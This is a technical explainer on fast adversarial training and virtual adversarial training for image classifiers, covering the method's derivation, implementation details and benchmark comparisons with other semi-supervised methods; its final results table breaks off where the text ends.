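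Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this explanation after restricting multi-step training to perturbations in which every entry was exactly +ε or −ε. Training worked as well as before (50.64 per cent, against 50.48 per cent). They argue that a random start helps by shortening the final perturbation. At Wong and colleagues' settings, the perturbation's average length matches that of a plain sign step of about 7/255. Plain steps of that size gave 45.35 per cent, against 45.60 per cent with the random start; both figures come from training that stopped before any collapse. The random start also failed completely at a radius of 10/255.

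Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at x and at a random nearby point differ in direction. The penalty keeps the loss surface closer to linear but requires much more computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign step by step and found they could drop the alignment and keep only the random noise added to the image.

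*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same code and training settings. The table gives some of its results for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, together with Pan's later method. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sign step | 37.3% | 33 min |
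| Random start | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Larger random start, no clipping to ε (N-FGSM) | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min |
| Removing label information (LIET) | 50.0% | 43 min |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 63 min |
| Multi-step (PGD) | 44.3% | 116 min |
| Multi-step (PGD) with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 min |

The plain sign step scores above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the best version of each network from the whole run. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat multi-step training. The one-step methods easily beat plain PGD training, but they use averaged weights and it does not. When multi-step training also uses averaged weights, the best one-step methods roughly match it on CIFAR-10 and take about half the time or less.

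Like many such methods, Pan's adds a smoothing penalty to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. This penalty is the squared distance between the network's scores for the unaltered and perturbed images, and a second penalty applies to these differences across the whole batch. After each pass through the data, the method measures accuracy under PGD. If this falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Two of four runs collapsed without this reset and none of four did with it, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent. The reset was triggered in only one of the four runs that had it, and it cannot rescue plain sign-step training, because the running average collapses there too.

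A method that works on CIFAR-10 can fail on other data sets. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue. N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.90 per cent. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.54 per cent with the same settings it used on every other data set.

SORA adjusts the step length to the curvature of the loss. It compares the slope at the start and end of the step, then estimates where the loss peaks by assuming the slope changes at a constant rate. If the slope has halved by the end, the peak is at twice the current step length, and if it is equally steep downhill by the end, the peak is halfway along the step. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA uses it to set the step length for the next batch. On CIFAR-10 it nearly always used the longest step allowed, but on PathMNIST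 it kept adjusting the length.

SORA also draws a random step length for each pixel, so Teymourian and colleagues tested this and the curvature estimate separately on PathMNIST. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell only from 45.56 to 45.35 per cent without the random lengths, but to 17.23 per cent without the curvature estimate.

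## Virtual adversarial training and the zero gradient

One-step adversarial training needs a label for every input. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) removed this requirement by replacing the label with the model's own prediction. The gradient at the unperturbed input is then zero, so virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the curvature to find the worst direction, which takes only one extra gradient computation.

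### Why the gradient vanishes

Fix the parameters at their current values, θ̂, and write the smoothing penalty at x as a function of the perturbation:

D(r) = Σ p(y|x) ln ( p(y|x) / p(y|x + r) ).

VAT searches for the perturbation r that maximises D(r), with an L2 norm of at most ε. D has its minimum at r = 0, where the two predictions are equal, so its gradient there is zero.

The gradient of D is −Σ p(y|x) ∇ ln p(y|x + r). At r = 0, each term p∇ ln p equals ∇p, so the gradient is −∇Σ p(y|x). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

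The loss on a known label contains only one of these terms, so nothing cancels it. In the toy cat-and-dog classifier at x = (0, 0), the gradient of the loss is (−1.5, −2) for "cat" and (1.5, 2) for "dog". The model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the weighted sum is (0, 0) and a one-step method would have no direction to follow.

### The worst direction for a small step

Near r = 0, the first term of D that doesn't vanish is the second-order one:

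D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian of D at r = 0. H is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and none of the eigenvalues is negative because r = 0 is a minimum. Any perturbation of length ε has the form r = ε(c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …), where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Substituting this gives

½ rᵀHr = ½ ε² (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …).

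The bracket is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so its maximum is λ₁, reached when all the weight is on u₁. The worst small perturbation is therefore ε times the dominant eigenvector, and it raises the divergence to about ½ε²λ₁.

Computing H itself and finding its eigenvectors would take too long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and each image has a different Hessian. The time to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

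### Power iteration without the matrix

Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. It starts with a random unit vector d (d no longer stands for the number of inputs), which can be written as c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …. Multiplying by H gives λ₁c₁u₁ + λ₂c₂u₂ + …, so the part along u₁ grows the most. Rescaling to length 1 and repeating turns d towards u₁, unless d starts out perpendicular to it.

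The product Hd doesn't require H. The Hessian describes how the gradient of D changes, so for a small number ξ (xi),

∇D(ξd) ≈ ∇D(0) + ξHd = ξHd.

The zero gradient that defeated the one-step method is now useful, because it leaves only one gradient to compute. Rescaling removes the factor ξ as well, so each iteration is

d ← ∇D(ξd) / ‖∇D(ξd)‖.

Hd can also be calculated exactly. *Taming Curvature* (2026), which uses such products to study training, estimates that this takes roughly as much compute as two backward passes. Miyato and colleagues knew of the exact method in 2015 but avoided it because it was awkward to program in some software of the time.

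For the toy classifier at x = (0, 0), H has the rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). One iteration starting from d = (1, 0) computes Hd = (2.25, 3) and divides it by its length, 3.75, to give (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the dominant eigenvector. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08). The quadratic formula then gives a KL divergence of 0.0313, and the true value is 0.0309.

With a single iteration, the perturbation is r = εg/‖g‖, where g = ∇D(ξd). This is the formula for one-step L2 adversarial training, except that the gradient is evaluated at a point slightly away from x and doesn't use a label.

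### The algorithm line by line

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs, labelled or unlabelled, and compute the prediction p(·|x, θ̂) for each. Keep these predictions as fixed numbers.
2. For each input, draw a vector of Gaussian noise and divide it by its length to get d.
3. Compute the prediction at x + ξd and its KL divergence from the stored prediction. Run a backward pass to get g, the gradient of this divergence with respect to the perturbation.
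4. Replace d with g/‖g‖. Carry out lines 3 and 4 K times in total.
5. Set r = εd.
6. Compute the divergence between the stored prediction and p(·|x + r, θ), average it over the batch, and run a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to θ.
7. Multiply this gradient by α, add the gradient of the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and update θ.

The algorithm in Miyato and colleagues' 2017 paper omits the factor ε. It sets r to g/‖g‖, which always has length 1, although the paper's equation for r includes ε. This is a misprint, as the algorithm in the 2015 paper returns εd, and so does the code in Mohammadi's *Add virtual adversarial training loss*, an adaptation of the original program. Anyone who followed the printed version would train with a radius of 1 whatever value of ε they chose.

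Each VAT update takes K + 2 backward passes: K for the search, one for the penalty and one for the ordinary loss. With K = 1, VAT takes three passes where ordinary training takes one, hence the 2017 paper's estimate that it takes at most three times as much computation.

That estimate assumes batches of equal size. In their semi-supervised experiments on CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues used 32 labelled images for the loss and 128 images for the penalty. Each update therefore required 32 + 128 + 128 = 288 backward computations on single images, nine times as many as training on the 32 labelled images alone.

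### Two blocked gradients

Software that computes derivatives automatically follows every route by which θ affects the penalty. VAT deliberately blocks two of these routes.

The first runs through the perturbation. Changing θ changes the worst direction, so r depends on θ, but line 6 treats r as a constant. In their 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues found the derivative of r with respect to θ so volatile that the penalty didn't work well when they included it. Leaving it out gave lower test error and smoother predictions. It also saves computation, because r is itself computed from a gradient, so finding its derivative would require differentiating a second time.

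A theoretical argument also supports this block. If r is exactly the worst perturbation of length ε, rotating it slightly doesn't change the divergence to first order, so the omitted derivative would contribute nothing. After one power iteration, r is usually only close to the worst perturbation, so the argument holds only approximately.

The second route is through the prediction at x, which also depends on θ. If the gradient were not blocked there, a training step would move the predictions at x and x + r towards each other. Blocking it makes the prediction at x a fixed target, like a label, so the penalty's gradient acts only through the prediction at x + r. Miyato and colleagues justify this choice by reporting that it lowered test error further.

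The derivation also assumes that both predictions come from the same network. Dropout can break this assumption by switching off different units in the two passes. The divergence is then positive even at r = 0, and its gradient there is generally not zero. When ξ is tiny, this gradient can be much larger than ξHd, so the search direction is determined mostly by the random difference between the two dropout masks.

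### The Hessian is the Fisher matrix

The structure of H explains why so few iterations are needed. A classifier's last layer usually computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. Here, let J be the Jacobian of the scores instead of the probabilities, with C rows, one for each class.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) lists the derivatives needed. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the scores is the new prediction minus the reference prediction. By the chain rule,

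∇D(r) = J(x + r)ᵀ [ p(x + r) − p(x) ],

where p(x) is the list of C probabilities at x. At r = 0 the bracket is zero, and so is the gradient. Differentiating once more gives one term from the change in J and another from the change in the bracket. The first is multiplied by the bracket itself, so it vanishes at r = 0. The second gives

H = Jᵀ ( diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal, and ppᵀ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j.

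This formula contains only first derivatives of the scores. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and their scores are made of linear pieces with no curvature of their own. H can still be nonzero, because the curvature comes from the softmax and the divergence.

The Fisher matrix comes from statistics, where it measures how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters. In VAT the input x takes the place of the parameters:

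F = Σ p(y|x) ∇ ln p(y|x) ∇ ln p(y|x)ᵀ.

For a softmax classifier, ∇ ln p(y|x) is row y of J minus the average of the rows, weighted by the class probabilities. F is therefore the covariance matrix of the rows of J, and writing it out gives the formula for H. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. In the toy classifier, the score for "cat" is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the score for "dog" can be set to 0, so the rows of J are (3, 4) and (0, 0). At x = (0, 0) their average is (1.5, 2), and their covariance matrix has the rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4), as before.

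The covariance is large only if several classes have substantial probability and their scores change differently with the input. For two classes, with p the probability of one of them, the dominant eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between the two rows. In the toy classifier this is 6.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.25 when p = 0.99. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by making the scores less sensitive to the input or by making the model more confident.

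Miyato and colleagues demonstrated how VAT uses unlabelled data to move the decision boundary, using 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the boundary ran through clusters of points, and the penalty was largest for the points near it. As training continued, the boundary moved away from these points until the model gave points in the same cluster the same label.

### Why one iteration is often enough

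The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it does not send to zero. H is built from the C rows of J after subtracting their weighted average. The resulting C vectors have a weighted sum of zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and the rank of H is at most C − 1. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) prove this bound in *Model-centric Data Manifold* and point out how low it is in practice. It is 9 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, and 999 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 150,528 input dimensions.

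All the other directions leave the prediction unchanged to second order. Grementieri and Fioresi illustrated this with a network trained on MNIST. They could turn one digit into another by following the sensitive directions from point to point. Moving at right angles to these directions added noise to the image, and the network still classified it confidently long after people could no longer read the digit.

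With two classes, H has rank at most 1, so it has a single sensitive direction. Multiplying any starting vector by H gives a multiple of that direction, so one iteration finds it exactly unless the starting vector is perpendicular to it. This is why the toy classifier needed only one step.

With more classes, the speed of power iteration depends on the eigenvalues of H. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the dominant eigenvector is (1, 0), and start from d = (0.6, 0.8). dᵀHd measures how much a small step along d changes the prediction, and its maximum over unit vectors is 4.

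| Iterations | d | dᵀHd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | 2.08 |
| 1 | (0.949, 0.316) | 3.70 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.083) | 3.98 |

Each iteration divides the ratio of the second entry to the first by 4. In general it multiplies the ratio by λ₂/λ₁, so power iteration converges slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are close. If they were 4 and 3.9, reducing the ratio tenfold would take 91 iterations. The slow convergence would matter little, though, because every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors would do at least 97.5 per cent of the maximum damage.

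High dimension could be a more serious obstacle if H did not have low rank. *Taming Curvature* notes that the overlap between a random starting vector and the dominant eigenvector shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the dimension, which is about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The first multiplication by H solves most of this problem by removing everything outside the C − 1 sensitive directions.

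With 782 zero eigenvalues added, the example above has as many dimensions as an MNIST image. The average dᵀHd for a random direction is then 5/784, or about 0.006. If the random start has equal components along the first two eigenvectors, a single iteration raises dᵀHd to 3.82.

Miyato and colleagues found that the penalty rose sharply between K = 0 and K = 1 and then levelled off. Increasing K from one to four left the CIFAR-10 test error at about 14.2 per cent. They concluded that λ₁ must be much larger than λ₂. That doesn't follow, because low rank alone could produce the same pattern. If all nine non-zero eigenvalues were equal, one iteration would already reach the maximum. Miyato and colleagues also warn that K = 1 may not be enough for every model and data set.

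Later methods have kept the single iteration, including *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), which applies the derivation to radio signals. H has such low rank that its dominant eigenvector can also be computed exactly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, using a matrix with only C rows and columns.

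### The sign of r and the size of ε

The quadratic formula gives r and −r the same value, so it can't determine which of the two is worse. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) remark in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* that an eigenvector gives "a straight line, not a direction". In VAT the sign depends on the random start. In the toy classifier, starting from (1, 0) leads to (0.6, 0.8), and starting from (−1, 0) leads to (−0.6, −0.8).

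The choice makes no difference at x = (0, 0), because the toy classifier gives both labels a probability of 0.5 there, but it matters where the prediction is uneven. The table shows the divergence for steps along the dominant eigenvector from a point where the probability of "cat" is 0.9.

| ε | Quadratic estimate | Step towards "dog" | Step towards "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0113 | 0.0129 | 0.0099 |
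| 1 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 0.40 |

With the short step, the divergences for the two signs differ by about 30 per cent. With the long step, moving towards "dog" changes the classifier's answer and raises the divergence almost six times as much as moving the opposite way, which only makes the model more confident.

The better sign is simple to choose. Zhao and colleagues, who aim to attack a classifier, take the sign that raises the loss on the correct label. The semi-supervised learning library Shadow computes the divergence at x + r and x − r and keeps the sign that gives the larger value, which requires two more forward passes but no label. According to Shadow's documentation, the original VAT program has no such correction.

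The table also shows that the quadratic formula is very inaccurate when ε is large. It ignores terms of third order and above, so doubling ε multiplies the estimate by four but the largest ignored term by eight. Zhang and colleagues measured the ignored part for several image classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, and concluded that it is negligible. For one network it was 0.00068, compared with a dominant eigenvalue of 0.77. However, the ignored part should be compared with the estimated divergence, which also contains the squared length of the perturbation and so can be far smaller than the eigenvalue when the perturbation is short.

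VAT uses large perturbations. For training without data augmentation, the commands in the original code repository, *vat tf*, set the perturbation radius ε to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Miyato and colleagues report that the perturbed images were almost unrecognisable at the best radius for CIFAR-10.

At such distances the direction can be wrong as well as the predicted size, because H describes only the immediate surroundings of x. The prediction may hardly change at first along one direction and then change abruptly at a decision boundary, while another direction with more curvature at x may never reach one. The proof that the dominant eigenvector is the worst direction doesn't cover this case, so only experiments can justify VAT at these radii.

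### Rounding error and the choice of ξ

A smaller ξ gives a better estimate of Hd in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small ξ can be lost to rounding. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶ in all their 2017 experiments.

For a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 10⁻⁶ changes each of the 3,072 inputs by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. But 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so when the step is added to pixel values in this range, rounding leaves about nine out of ten unchanged and moves most of the others by the full 6 × 10⁻⁸. The perturbed input is then only a crude approximation to x + ξd. Rounding errors are much smaller near zero, where 32-bit numbers are more closely spaced. This helps with MNIST, where most pixels are black, and with the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, whose preprocessing (whitening) normally centres the inputs on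 zero.

The same problem occurs at the output, where the gradient depends on the small difference p(x + ξd) − p(x). If rounding makes this difference exactly zero, the gradient and the perturbation are also zero. Shadow includes an optional warning for this failure.

If the difference is instead mostly rounding noise, the backward pass still multiplies that noise by Jᵀ, which gives a random mixture of the rows of J. This mixture isn't the dominant eigenvector, but it usually disturbs the prediction far more than a random direction in the input space does. This may be one reason implementations with ξ = 10⁻⁶ work at all.

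The value of ξ varies widely in public code. CleverHans, a library of adversarial attacks, uses ξ = 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers by default, and PyTorch Adapt's *vat loss* and Mohammadi's version have the same default. Shadow sets both ξ and ε to 1 by default. Another PyTorch implementation, *adv.py*, has ξ = 10 and ε = 1, so it takes the gradient ten times as far from x as the final perturbation reaches.

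Values of ξ this large avoid rounding error, but the result no longer estimates the curvature at x. This does no harm in the toy classifier, because the gradient of D lies along (3, 4) wherever it isn't zero, but in a deep network the gradient's direction may vary from point to point. The range between too small and too large is wide. For a CIFAR-10 image, ξ = 0.01 changes each input by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is some 3,000 times the spacing of 32-bit numbers just below 1, yet this ξ is only a thousandth of ε = 10.

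*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a variant that departs further from the derivation. The variant changes one input value at a time and measures the effect on the divergence, which takes 3,073 forward passes per iteration for a CIFAR-10 image instead of one forward and one backward pass. It also measures the effects around x + d, where d has length 1, and adds the resulting gradient to d instead of replacing d with it. The harmless parts of the random start therefore don't disappear after the first iteration, and the method loses the advantage of low rank.

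### One setting or two

For small ε, the penalty's contribution to the training objective is approximately

½ αε² × average of λ₁(x).

When ε is small, the penalty depends on α and ε approximately through the product αε², so doubling ε has about the same effect as multiplying α by four. In the toy classifier at x = (0, 0), the penalty is 0.120 with α = 1 and ε = 0.2, and 0.124 with α = 4 and ε = 0.1. This no longer holds when ε is large. The penalty is 4.31 with α = 1 and ε = 2, but 7.25 with α = 4 and ε = 1.

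Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and adjusted only ε. From experience, they recommend adjusting ε first, but add that for large ε the best results may require adjusting both.

### Independence from the parameters

Two networks with identical predictions have the same VAT penalty, but a penalty on large weights can differ between them. In a ReLU network, for instance, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the sum of the squared weights.

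The 2015 paper by Miyato and colleagues uses linear regression to illustrate that the VAT penalty doesn't depend on how a model is parameterised. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean θx and fixed variance s², its VAT penalty is exactly ε²θ²/(2s²), which looks like a penalty on the squared weight. The same model can also be written with mean θ³x. A slope of 8 then corresponds to θ = 2 instead of θ = 8, so the squared weight falls from 64 to 4. The VAT penalty is 32ε²/s² in both versions because it depends on the slope.

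The best achievable predictions therefore don't depend on how the model is parameterised, although training can take a different path towards them because gradient descent works on the parameters. The penalty does depend on the units of the input. Rescaling pixel values from a 0 to 1 range to a 0 to 255 range makes the same perturbation 255 times as long, so ε has to grow by the same factor.

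## Virtual adversarial training tested against random noise on images

In their 2017 paper, Miyato and colleagues tested whether VAT's search for the worst direction is worth the extra computation by comparing it with random noise. They set the number of power iterations, K, to zero, so VAT keeps the random direction it starts from and becomes random perturbation training. The rest of the method stays the same.

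### Test errors with and without the search

The table gives the test errors. In the first two rows, every training image had a label. In the other rows, the networks learned from a small number of labelled images and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones.

| Data set | Labels | No penalty | Random direction | VAT | Reduction from random to VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% | 24% |
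| CIFAR-10 | All | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% | 8% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58% | 1.27% | 20% |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% | 80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% | 20% |

VAT had a lower error than random noise in every comparison, but when all the images had labels, random noise gave roughly half of VAT's benefit. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the average error was 1.11 per cent without a penalty, 0.84 per cent with random noise and 0.64 per cent with VAT. Label-based adversarial training fell between random noise and VAT, with an error of 0.79 per cent under an L-infinity limit and 0.71 per cent under an L2 limit.

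The search made by far the largest difference on MNIST with 100 labels, where it removed four out of five errors. The error with random noise also varied much more there, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points over three runs, compared with 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the gap of 0.31 points was smaller than the standard deviation of the random-noise runs (0.54), so three runs are too few to establish a difference. Miyato and colleagues gave no results for training on the few labelled images alone, so the benefit of random noise can't be measured from their results.

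Miyato and colleagues made the comparison on MNIST with all labels fairer to random noise by testing longer perturbations for it, since a random perturbation has to be longer than a chosen one to do the same damage. They tried lengths from 1 to 50 for random noise and from 0.05 to 5 for VAT, and chose the best length for each method on images held out from training.

Miyato and colleagues' 2015 paper had already compared VAT with random noise on two artificial data sets, Moons and Circles. Each had 16 training points on two curves in a plane, which they embedded in 100 dimensions. Random noise produced a sensible boundary between the curves on Moons but not on Circles, while VAT and adversarial training succeeded on both. Most random directions in 100 dimensions point out of the data's plane, and much of the noise therefore does not affect the boundary.

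Using more than one power iteration (K) did not improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a larger network, the test error was 14.18 per cent with K = 1, 14.19 with K = 2 and 14.25 with K = 4. The standard deviations were between 0.16 and 0.38, so this comparison could have missed a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points, but not one as large as the 3.7 points between K = 0 and K = 1 on the smaller network. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary images, and a single iteration is too few to represent a strong attack.

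### Is the advantage only less noise in training?

Miyato and colleagues considered two explanations for VAT's advantage. One is that using a new random direction at every step makes the gradient of the penalty noisy, which could slow learning. The other is that penalising the worst direction works better than penalising the average one. If gradient noise were the whole explanation, averaging over more random draws would remove VAT's advantage.

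The researchers measured the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient across batches and perturbations, and divided it by the length of the average gradient. On MNIST, this relative noise was up to three times as large for random perturbations as for VAT. To compensate, they trained a network with nine random perturbations per image, since averaging nine independent draws divides the standard deviation by √9 = 3. They also tuned the weight α for random training, where 7 worked best, and kept α = 1 for VAT.

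Early in training, the averaged random gradient was no noisier than VAT's. Training with random perturbations still ended with worse performance, and the network trained with VAT was harder to disturb in its worst direction. Averaging nine random draws also required more computation, with ten backward passes per update (nine for the penalty and one for the ordinary loss) compared with three for VAT.

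This is good evidence that gradient noise doesn't explain the whole gap on MNIST, but Miyato and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the other data sets. Both methods used ε = 2 in the test, which was the best radius for VAT. H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues on MNIST, so for small perturbations the average penalty in a random direction is at most 9/784 of the worst-case penalty. Random training would need α of at least 87, or perturbations of length at least 19, to match it. The main comparison allowed such lengths but the nine-draw test did not, so the random penalty in the nine-draw test was probably much weaker than VAT's.

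The experiment also doesn't show which property of VAT's direction matters. A power iteration removes the directions that have no effect on the prediction and favours the most damaging of those that remain. Choosing at random among the nine or fewer sensitive directions would separate these two effects, but Miyato and colleagues did not try it. Their preferred explanation, that penalising the maximum rather than the average helps, is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it.

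### The entropy term

For their best results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with few labels, Miyato and colleagues added another penalty to VAT, the average entropy of the predictions:

−Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x).

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. It is 0.69 for the prediction (0.5, 0.5) and 0.06 for (0.99, 0.01), so penalising entropy favours confident predictions. Like the smoothing penalty, the entropy penalty needs no labels. Adding it reduced the larger network's error from 5.77 to 4.28 per cent on SVHN and from 14.18 to 13.15 per cent on CIFAR-10.

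The entropy term doesn't work well alone. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tried it on points along two interlocking curves. The network became extremely confident at every point, but its boundary still cut through the unlabelled data and wiggled around individual points. A network can become this confident just by making its scores larger. The smoothing penalty discourages such a boundary because the penalty is largest for points near the boundary.

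Simple changes to the training images helped even more on CIFAR-10. When Miyato and colleagues shifted images by up to two pixels and flipped some horizontally, VAT's error fell from 14.18 to 11.36 per cent without the entropy term, and to 10.55 per cent with it. Such label-preserving changes, called data augmentation, later displaced VAT.

### How far to perturb

VAT's best radius for CIFAR-10 is very large, but its perturbation always has the full length ε, so the penalty acts on the surface of the permitted ball and only indirectly on its interior. To address this, Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, increased ε gradually during training. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, their version of VAT, which includes the entropy term, had an error of 13.68 per cent with ε fixed at 6, 14.31 per cent with ε fixed at 10, and 13.26 per cent when ε rose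 to 10 over 400,000 training steps. The improvement over a fixed radius of 6 is modest, but the change requires almost no extra computation.

Miyato and colleagues also examined robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained one network with VAT and one without, used each to generate a set of perturbed images, and tested both networks on both sets. When the perturbations had a length of about 1, which leaves the images barely recognisable to people, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes on both sets. But the perturbations came from VAT's own approximate search, so the test doesn't show how the network would fare against a determined attacker.

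### How stability spreads a label

A stability penalty can make up for missing labels because it spreads labels along chains of neighbouring inputs. If the predicted label were constant within a distance ε of every training input, any two training inputs less than 2ε apart would share a predicted label, because the balls of radius ε around them overlap.

A version of the argument still holds for real classifiers, which are not perfectly stable. Let m be the share of inputs truly belonging to one class that the classifier labels wrongly. Assume that the class is well connected in the sense theorists call expansion, meaning that for any set containing at most half of the class, the inputs within ε of that set (including the set itself) make up at least c times its share, where c is greater than 1.

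If m is at most one half, the inputs within ε of a wrongly labelled one make up at least cm of the class. At least (c − 1)m of the class is therefore labelled correctly but lies within ε of an input with a different predicted label. The classifier is unstable at all of these inputs. If u is the share of the class at which the prediction is unstable, then

m ≤ u / (c − 1).

With c = 3 and u = 2 per cent, the classifier mislabels at most 1 per cent of the class. The labelled examples only have to get it to label more than half of the class correctly, and stability then keeps the errors within that limit.

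The argument depends on c being well above 1. Photographs of two different dogs can be far apart pixel by pixel, and a ball around one may contain little except slightly altered copies of it. In that case, c is close to 1 and the bound is useless. A larger ε makes c larger, but it may also connect images of different classes.

Suzuki and Sato illustrate the problem with 80 points on two interlocking crescents, a quarter of them labelled. VAT drew a boundary straight through a crescent when ε was small, and its perturbations could jump from one crescent to the other when ε was large. The boundary followed the crescents when the method could also slide points along them, although Suzuki and Sato acknowledge that this implicitly gives the method the label information.

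### A shared test of learning from few labels

By 2018 researchers had several methods for learning from few labels, but had tested them on different networks with different training procedures. Oliver and colleagues ran the main methods on the same network and gave each one 1,000 trials to find good settings. They did the same for a baseline that used only the labelled images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
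|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with the entropy term | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Pseudo-labelling treats the network's own confident predictions as correct labels. The Π-model penalises differences between two predictions for the same image under random noise, random augmentation and dropout. Mean Teacher is similar, but takes its target from a running average of the network's weights. Among methods used alone, VAT had the lowest error on CIFAR-10, 2.5 points below the Π-model, and was level with Mean Teacher on SVHN. The gap between VAT and the Π-model is independent support for searching for an adversarial direction, but this comparison is less controlled than the one with K = 0 because the Π-model differs from VAT in more than the direction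 of the perturbation.

All the methods showed smaller improvements when the baseline was well tuned. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-model cut the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85 to 12.36 per cent, but in the shared test it cut the error from 20.26 to 16.37 per cent. Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, heavily regularised network on the 4,000 labelled images alone. Its error was 13.4 per cent, almost as low as the standard network's error with VAT and the entropy term.

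Oliver and colleagues also tested what happens when the unlabelled images come from the wrong classes. The network had to distinguish six kinds of animal, with 400 labelled images of each, while some or all of the unlabelled images showed other things, such as vehicles. All the methods performed worse with this mismatch, and adding unlabelled images could make a network perform worse than using none. A smoothing penalty cannot detect when an image belongs to none of the classes. They didn't readjust the settings for this experiment, so better tuning might reduce the harm.

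A further objection is that the labelled images held out to choose settings such as ε can outnumber those used for training. The standard SVHN benchmark allows about 7,000 held-out images alongside 1,000 labelled training images, and Miyato and colleagues held out 1,000 in their MNIST experiment with 100 labels. Anyone with so many labelled images would normally train on them. By a conservative calculation from Oliver and colleagues, it takes nearly 20,000 held-out images to be 95 per cent sure of an error rate to within one percentage point. With a held-out set a tenth the size of the training set, they couldn't reliably tell the methods apart. VAT has few settings to choose, but its best ε in their study was 6 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for SVHN, so it still needs some tuning.

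### Strong augmentation overtakes VAT

The methods that overtook VAT made much larger changes to the images. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) used random combinations of operations such as rotating an image by up to 30 degrees, shearing it, changing its colours and covering a square patch with grey. These changes are very large when measured pixel by pixel, but people can usually still recognise the object.

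FixMatch makes a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image by shifting it slightly and sometimes flipping it. If the network gives one class a probability of at least 0.95 on this copy, FixMatch takes that class as the label. It then trains the network to predict that label for a strongly altered copy, and ignores images on which the network is less certain. An earlier method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), also compares weakly and strongly altered copies and ignores uncertain predictions, but uses a sharpened probability distribution as the target instead of a single label.

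Sohn and colleagues tested the methods with the same code and type of network. The figures for FixMatch and the labels-only network are both for RandAugment, a set of random alterations.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, strongly altered | 39.12% | 12.74% | 10.89% |
| VAT | 36.03% | – | – |
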